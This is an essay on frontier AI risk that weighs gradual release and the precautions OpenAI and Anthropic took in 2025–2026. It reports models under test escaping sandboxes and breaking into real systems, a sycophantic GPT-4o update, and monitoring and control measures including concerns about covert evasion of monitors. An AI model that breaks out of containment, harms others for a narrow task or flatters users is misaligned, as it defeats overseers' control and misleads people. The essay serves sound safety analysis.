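It is hard to assess a new model's risk without some comparison with alternatives. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge models with public weights by the risk they add beyond that of existing technology, such as closed models and internet search. Without that comparison, a regulator might restrict a model for giving information that anyone can find in a library. That would inconvenience students and researchers but hardly slow an attacker.

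Absolute risk is also very difficult to measure. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. To know how often either is wrong, they would need the correct answers, which may be expensive to obtain, arrive too late or never become known. People may also have trusted the old process for years without checking it properly. Chen and colleagues therefore propose ways to compare the two without the correct answers.

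Their example also shows a problem with comparing a new model to a rival's. If a new system replaces an old one and is no more dangerous, total risk doesn't rise. But when a company releases a model, its rivals' models usually remain in use, so the new model can add to total risk even if it is no more dangerous than theirs.

Even an accurate measure of added risk can understate the industry's total risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing the same irreversible disaster. If two go ahead, the total risk is 75 per cent, and the third raises it to 87.5 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that it adds only 12.5 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Those three contributions add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the risk that the companies create together.

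The gap almost disappears when the risks are small. If each company has a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster, the third adds 0.98 points to a total of just under 3 per cent. So a company's argument that its own contribution hardly matters is strongest when other companies have already made a disaster likely.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could correctly say that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable for failing to protect the worker.

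AI companies have a better excuse than the mines if stopping alone would make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument depends on what the other developers would do. If they would also prefer to stop as long as everyone else did, each company could be taking a risk that none of them wants because it can't be sure the others would stop.

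Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it can. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition holds. OpenAI would need just as much information about its rivals to lower its own standards.

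## Have precautions risen as models became more capable?

OpenAI and Anthropic added to their precautions many times between May 2025 and November 2026, although Anthropic also dropped an important commitment. If the argument about small steps is right, AI companies' precautions should instead fall further behind with every release, because no release looks different enough from the last to justify more. What triggered each change matters as much as whether it strengthened or weakened precautions. A company that tightens its safeguards when a model nears a fixed threshold is responding to the model's total capability, while a company that waits for an unusually large step or an accident can miss a danger that builds up gradually.

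| Date | Change | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic brought in stricter safeguards, called ASL-3 | A threshold it might have reached |
| February–March 2026 | OpenAI added safeguards for High cybersecurity ability | A threshold it might have reached |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | Competition, politics and higher thresholds ahead |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | A large step in hacking ability |
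| July–August 2026 | OpenAI halted some research and extended its monitoring | A break-in by its own models |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some work on Astra | A threshold it might have reached |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models | A research model that reached the internet |
| October–November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors closer access | No single event |

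### Safeguards that came before an accident

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 mainly protects against people with modest resources and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the need to comply had pushed it to make these classifiers more accurate. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the timing supports its claim, because it put the safeguards in place before it was sure that any model needed them.

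Having a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name. Because of the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. ASL-3 had been in force for only fifteen months when Anthropic disclosed the gap.

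OpenAI also acted before it was sure that its models were dangerous. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it set out plans for more safeguards and testing. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported its warning that December that upcoming models would probably reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already testing Aardvark, a tool that helps software developers find security flaws before attackers do. The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out two months after the warning.

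OpenAI extended this protection to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, building on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It describes the new safeguards as the result of a "months-long" effort, so some of the work must have begun well before the release.

OpenAI used three sets of tests to decide whether GPT-5.4 Thinking needed those safeguards. The model had to solve professional-level hacking puzzles, find and exploit flaws in real web applications, and attack simulated computer networks. It exceeded the warning level OpenAI had set for each. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the High rating was a precaution, because the tests leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult, such as defenders who notice an intruder.

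The system card mainly compares GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. On the eleven network exercises that both models attempted, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed ten. But on the full set of fifteen, GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed eleven, so the newer model seemed slightly less dangerous. Neither comparison determined the precautions, because the warning levels were the same whichever earlier model was used for comparison. This is good evidence against the claim that precautions depend only on the size of the latest step.

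### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Also in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its policy, its general commitment to keep risk at an acceptable level. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place.

Anthropic gave three reasons. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were often unclear. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards that more capable models would need seemed impossible for one company to put in place. For instance, the research organisation RAND calls its highest security standard, aimed at stopping the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

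Anthropic calls the range of unclear results a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't make a strong argument that they are safe. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, so the argument that they are dangerous is also weak.

Uncertainty of this kind led Anthropic to add safeguards in May 2025, when the burden was manageable. By 2026, it was part of the company's reason for abandoning a promise that could have been much harder to keep. If a company treats a possible danger as real only when the precaution is easy to take, its safeguards will be weakest against the most serious dangers.

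Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability. The change did not follow an accident or an unusually large step. A fixed threshold can protect against a long series of small steps only if the company doesn't revise it as its models get closer. Anthropic had left most of the safeguards above ASL-3 undefined, so it is hard to say exactly how much protection it gave up.

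Anthropic has also changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version changed the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If a model reached that level, Anthropic promised to pursue the relevant goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. By its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had updated the threshold again, and it now refers to the company's whole research staff. A threshold that changes between models has the same weakness as a moving baseline, even if there can be good reasons to improve the definition.

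Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, began with a negative view of Anthropic's new policy and became more positive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It did weaken its commitments about more capable models. For example, Anthropic had promised protection against theft by state hackers, but now recommends it for the whole industry instead.

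Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts public attention, and keeping it strongly signals that the danger is serious. Reporting that the risk is too high but defending the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, since eleven had adopted similar frameworks.

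Still, they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They point out that the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and gave it a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold. They think it is better to be open about this than to leave in place a promise that nobody will follow. They welcome the regular risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

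Their defence of the change is strongest if a unilateral pause was never realistic. Six months later, OpenAI showed that at least a short one was possible when it stopped some of its training for two weeks without waiting for its competitors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Two weeks is much easier to bear than the open-ended pause that Anthropic's old policy could have required, so OpenAI's example weakens their case without refuting it.

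### Tests that take longer than the gap between releases

Precautions also include the time people spend testing models for dangers. There is little public evidence about testing time, and it covers what testers found more than how many days they had for each model.

The clearest example is Anthropic's attempt to resolve ambiguity about biological risk. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. If a company releases a new model every eleven weeks, a six-month study that starts on release day will finish after two successors have come out. Even if testers spent as long on each model as they did in 2023, evidence that takes months to gather would arrive too late to inform the next release decision.

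Quick tests are not sufficient on their own. After its small set of tasks failed to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's ability, METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one from testing alone.

A similar problem affected Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy. The report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Opus 4.6 had done so well on the available tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. When the review came out, Anthropic had already released the next model, Opus 4.7.

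Some testing has become more thorough. To estimate how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would break its rules in ordinary use, OpenAI took real users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had the new model write the final reply. OpenAI also began testing long conversations about mental health in which a simulated user responds to the model.

GPT-5.4 Thinking's written reasoning proved harder to oversee than GPT-5 Thinking's. Two sets of tests accounted for most of the decline, and OpenAI said it would leave them out of future system cards until it had better versions. Dropping faulty tests is sensible, but it prevents readers of later cards from seeing whether the decline on those tests continued.

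### The failures of July 2026

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 in response to a large increase in hacking ability. Limiting access makes misuse by outsiders harder, but it does little about what the model may do while people are building and testing it. That proved to be the more urgent problem that summer.

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.

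OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and some training and testing with tools went unmonitored. Now detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI applies this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

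Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own policy required it to act, and it paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that Astra had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

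On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's test results, so we cannot tell how much it would have done in response to the threshold alone. It released Astra to the public in September, less than six weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical.

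On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner's system was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed some records, and that in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

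The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model and at least six others before anyone there knew about the break-in. Anyone who cited the company's clean record in June would have been wrong about the record, and possibly about what it implied for the next model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in public system cards so, as with the shuttle's O-rings, people had recorded the problem before it caused serious trouble. Anthropic made many of its changes in the month after it disclosed the incidents and also slowed its reinforcement learning, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

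Testers outside the companies had to change their methods too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise and turned off the model's usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that it no longer is.

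OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models on 20 September because of this and resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a stricter system with separate protections for research, staff use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also stop a research job, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

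Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so a model could have continued for an hour after the problem was detected. The 35-second limit applies only once someone has given the order, so it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. The automatic stop removes that delay, but only for internet access.

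### Letting outsiders in

Outside assessment of AI companies began to expand before the summer's failures. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The terms for outside evaluators became more generous in the autumn. When METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment (AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend), it had access only to the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It gave up the right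 to block their reports but could still require limited redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Assessors can get better access without the public getting better information. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. This may well be true of details about how a company uses AI to speed up its research, but readers would need the same details to check METR's conclusion.

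Assessors also lack an agreed standard. Cotra argues that it is premature to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety when companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A bank examiner can compare a bank's reserves with a legal minimum, but an assessor inside an AI company has no comparable threshold for the chance that a model will escape control.

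### Safe because it is still limited

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

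They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety argument based on limited capability gets weaker as models improve. Suppose a disaster happens only if the model is able to cause it, the model tries to, and the safeguards fail. If the chances of these are 1 per cent, 10 per cent and 50 per cent, the risk is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. If each release then doubles the chance that the model is able to cause the disaster, and nothing else changes, including the safeguards, after five releases that chance is 32 per cent. The risk is then 32 times higher than at the start, at 1.6 per cent, or about one in 60.

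Now suppose the model is certainly able to cause the disaster but has only a 0.1 per cent chance of trying. The risk is again one in 2,000. In this case, greater capability doesn't raise the risk, as long as the model stays as unlikely to try and the safeguards as likely to hold. Two companies could therefore report the same low risk today and face very different risks a year from now.

More capable models may also get better at hiding what they do from monitors, which would make the safeguards more likely to fail. In its August report, Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic lists several ways the case could be wrong, including that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It also gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment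 is unlikely. One is its experience with earlier models, which is weaker evidence when a new model differs more from them.

Anthropic had already raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The models also kept improving while METR was writing. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose by as much as it would usually rise in about ten months. METR's verdict on the July models may still be correct, but the reason for it is already less reassuring about their successors.

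In November, METR reached a similar conclusion about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold. An early warning is meant to leave time to prepare, and the company loses much of that time if experts are still unsure almost four months later whether the models have crossed the threshold.

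### Does vigilance rise only after something goes wrong?

Anthropic introduced ASL-3, and OpenAI introduced its safeguards for High cybersecurity ability, because of test results. The record therefore contradicts both the strongest version of the worry, that small steps prevent vigilance from ever rising, and the weaker claim that companies act only after visible failures.

The failures happened during testing, which the thresholds covered less well. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, so its rating did not require OpenAI to have those safeguards in place during testing. The framework was designed mainly to prevent outsiders from misusing a finished model, but OpenAI was still running the models that broke into Hugging Face internally. OpenAI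 has since said that it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework.

Companies have therefore been fairly good at preparing for dangers they had described in advance and tied to a threshold. But they tightened the containment of models during research and testing mostly after something had gone wrong, even though Anthropic had already published some of the warning signs. Companies could learn this way in 2026 because the break-ins did limited damage. A company that relies on this approach for more capable models assumes that the next failure will also do limited damage.

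## What is the case that gradual release makes AI safer?

Defenders of gradual release think safety usually improves as it did after the break-ins of 2026. People try something, find out what goes wrong while mistakes are still cheap, and correct it before the next attempt. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on four claims:

- Real use reveals harms that tests miss.
- Society adapts better to many small changes than to one large one.
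- Each system teaches developers how to make the next one safe.
- Holding models back stores up a larger jump.

One claim can be true even if another is false. For instance, a release might reveal a new kind of fraud but leave banks too little time to guard against it before the next model comes out.

### Trial and error

The idea dates back to at least 1988, when the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting harm and preventing it, as when a regulator bans a drug until its maker proves it safe. Resilience means learning from errors and recovering from them. Wildavsky thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but that resilience is usually better.

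*When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, explains the argument. When many people each take small risks, some of them get hurt, but society learns which dangers are real and how to handle them. A regulator who insists on "trial without error" forbids anything new until she can predict the results, but the knowledge she needs often comes only from trying. She may also push people towards a worse danger. For example, if a government blocks nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood.

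Wildavsky recognised that some errors are too damaging to learn from. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Katzman (1988), in a review also titled *Searching for Safety*, replied that good risk management needs both anticipation and a general ability to respond. He thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, while a general ability to respond might be a better use of resources for unfamiliar ones. Frontier AI is hard to place in this scheme because it is unfamiliar, which makes prediction difficult, but some of its possible failures are the kind that Wildavsky and Weiner wanted to prevent in advance.

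Wildavsky's argument also relies on trials being small and separate, so that everyone else can learn from one person's mistake. A company that changes the default model in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is running one very large trial.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI began releasing models gradually in February 2019 with GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company feared misuse, so it held back the full model and let selected news outlets try a demonstration. It later released a partial version, then the whole model months after the announcement. Some critics called the warnings a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

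In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI gives GPT-2 as an example of an approach it has abandoned. It used to expect AI to become world-changing in one leap, and prepared by treating weak models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and argues that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the release of GPT-2 and disputes this account. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step", and that none of its caution depended on expecting a leap. He also worries that if OpenAI treats its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake because nothing bad happened, it may demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it slows a later release.

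Brundage's argument is stronger, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a model is harmful while its developer can still turn it off. After OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, it could no longer turn the model off.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since moved closer to Brundage's account. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

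### What people did with GPT-3

From June 2020, OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 over the internet while keeping the model on its own computers. It started with a small group and a waiting list, limited how much each customer could use the model, and reviewed what customers planned to build. It dropped the waiting list only when it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had been particularly concerned about influence operations, organised campaigns to mislead the public. In practice, it detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some wrote spam for dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies.

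One early safeguard also targeted the wrong problem. People running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI later suspected that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk. It also found that academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing, and began building its own tests.

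This is good evidence that real use reveals harms developers don't expect, but weaker evidence that the harm OpenAI feared was rare. Spammers are fairly easy to spot, whereas anyone running an influence operation tries to look like an ordinary customer. OpenAI gave no breakdown of its cases and asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

OpenAI also expanded public access to GPT-3 slowly, which gave it time to learn from a few customers before admitting more. A company that releases a slightly better model to everyone on the same day is increasing capability gradually but not access, so any serious fault in the model could affect all its users at once.

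### The update that flattered its users

That happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Altman admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

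OpenAI reversed the update quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

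The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answer that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears that use reveals what tests miss. None of the automated tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. But its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and some expert testers said before the release that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because the automated tests gave good results and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". If it had given more weight to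 its testers, it might have caught the problem without involving the public.

The small trial shows that learning from use can mislead developers. Real users gave the update good ratings because they enjoyed the flattery, and OpenAI recognized the problem only when the update reached everyone and users complained. If the flattery had been subtler, users might have kept giving the model good ratings.

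OpenAI then promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and users seemed happy. It began adding tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

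OpenAI also learned that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This finding supports iterative deployment better than the sycophancy does, because no laboratory test of the model could have shown how people's habits had changed.

Releasing a model widely also exposes rare harms. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million active users when OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). If all of them used the faulty model, about 5,000 would be seriously harmed, and those harms would be the company's evidence of the fault.

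This is why some critics object to the whole approach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that OpenAI was engaged in "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry could get away with. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the company's reasoning an excuse to release products before making sure in isolation that they are safe.

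Chaudhry overstates the contrast with other industries, since websites test changes on their users all the time. OpenAI also tests its models before release. But volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking part and have agreed to the risk, while most people who used GPT-4o that weekend knew nothing about the update. Inviting volunteers to try models early partly answers this objection, but it can't protect non-users who are harmed when someone else misuses the product.

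### Does society get enough time to adapt?

OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition to AI that is generally smarter than humans would be better than a sudden one. People could experience the benefits and drawbacks, governments could pass laws and the economy could adjust, all "while the stakes are relatively low".

In 2026, Altman broadened the argument under the name of resilience. He writes that no AI company can ensure a good future alone, so society has to prepare for each new level of capability. If AI makes it easier to create a new pathogen, people will need defences that work against any pathogen. As models get better at hacking, defenders should use them to secure important software. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments, and promises cybersecurity help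 for organisations that can't spend as much as large companies. Altman adds that OpenAI still has to make its own systems safe.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that this reasoning supports a much slower pace than OpenAI's. He says a company that accepted it would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it didn't do years of research in secret and then release the results all at once.

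Full adaptation is too strict a standard, since people are arguably still adapting to social media. But a weaker version of Alexander's objection is hard to answer. If gradual release is meant to let society prepare, the time between releases should depend partly on how long preparation takes. A software company may be able to fix a security flaw in days, but a city could need years to install air cleaning in its schools. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1. Altman himself writes that the joint development of society and technology "requires time".

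Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. The unusually large step to GPT-6 Astra later lent some support to his doubt.

Alexander wants more time between releases, and Trager wants smaller changes. At a given rate of progress, a developer can't provide both, because more frequent releases make each step smaller but leave less time to adjust to it. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, society has about 26 days to adjust to each point whether releases are monthly or annual, and only slower progress would give it more time.

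Some evidence also suggests that institutions respond more readily to large steps than to small ones. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced in September that OpenAI was backing four California bills on AI safety, some of which it had previously declined to endorse. OpenAI changed its mind because of "the recent jump in capabilities". This is only one company's political decision, and that company had more information about the jump than most. Still, it fits badly with the idea that many small changes are what help people adapt.

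### Learning to make the next model safe

OpenAI used some lessons from GPT-3 to improve later models. It first saw GPT-3 as an internal research project, and removed less of the toxic text from the training data than it would have for a product. After seeing how people misused the model, OpenAI built programs to detect sexual content, hate speech and other material that broke its rules, and used them to clean the data for later models.

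As part of its long-term safety research, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow users' intentions. It found that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to the original. But OpenAI warned that safety and profit would not always go together, because more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate.

Models can also help directly with safety work. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to help moderate content, and AI-written criticism to help people notice flaws in a model's answers. Lehane describes the goal as using each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control, "not simply more capable".

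Alexander accepts that researchers learn more from real systems than from speculation, and that stronger models can be more informative to study. But the safety researchers he spoke to were already busy with existing models and wanted to understand them before the next ones arrived. One told him that the argument for moving faster had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. These conversations show that a steady supply of models doesn't help much if researchers lack the time to study them. But there were only a few, all from early 2023, so they can't establish how much researchers would gain from a new model today.

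Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. He expects some new models to differ so much from earlier ones that existing safety measures will fail, perhaps just when failure becomes more dangerous. How well the lessons from earlier models still apply would then depend on what had changed.

Even if developers learn something useful from every release, they may learn too slowly. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. Suppose each release adds 10 per cent to what developers know about safety and 20 per cent to what models can do. After ten releases, safety knowledge would be 2.6 times as great as at the start, but capability would be 6.2 times as great. A developer could truthfully list a lesson from every release while its safety knowledge fell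 further behind its models' capability. There are no agreed units for either quantity, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI is increasing the ratio.

### Does holding back store up a jump?

OpenAI's 2023 statement also warns against "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If a company improved its models in secret for five years and then released the latest one, everybody would face five years of change at once. The public experienced a smaller jump like this in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, because most people had not had access to Claude Mythos Preview.

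This is a good argument against hiding models while continuing to improve them. It doesn't apply in the same way to a company that also slows down development, because it has no stronger model waiting to be released. Showing that slower research also leads to a jump requires a further argument. Alexander sets out three that he guesses may be behind OpenAI's position.

The most direct argument for gradual release concerns computing power. If researchers leave easy improvements in AI methods undiscovered, an AI slightly smarter than people might find them and quickly become far smarter without new hardware. If researchers find those improvements first, further progress will depend on enormous computing centres, which take time to build and are hard to hide.

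Another argument concerns how the most careful developers should use a lead over their competitors. If they are two years ahead, they could slow down now and study fairly harmless models, or keep their lead and spend the two years studying dangerous ones just before anyone else can build them. It may also be better for a frightening but limited accident to happen early. Governments would have much longer to respond if it came five years before AI could cause a catastrophe than if it came five months before.

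Alexander doubts that the plan's three conditions will be met. He notes that leads in AI had not lasted, since several competitors had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The plan also requires companies that are racing now to become cautious later, when there is more money to be made, and governments to respond sensibly to an accident. If any of them fail, the world will have given up time for safety research and gained nothing.

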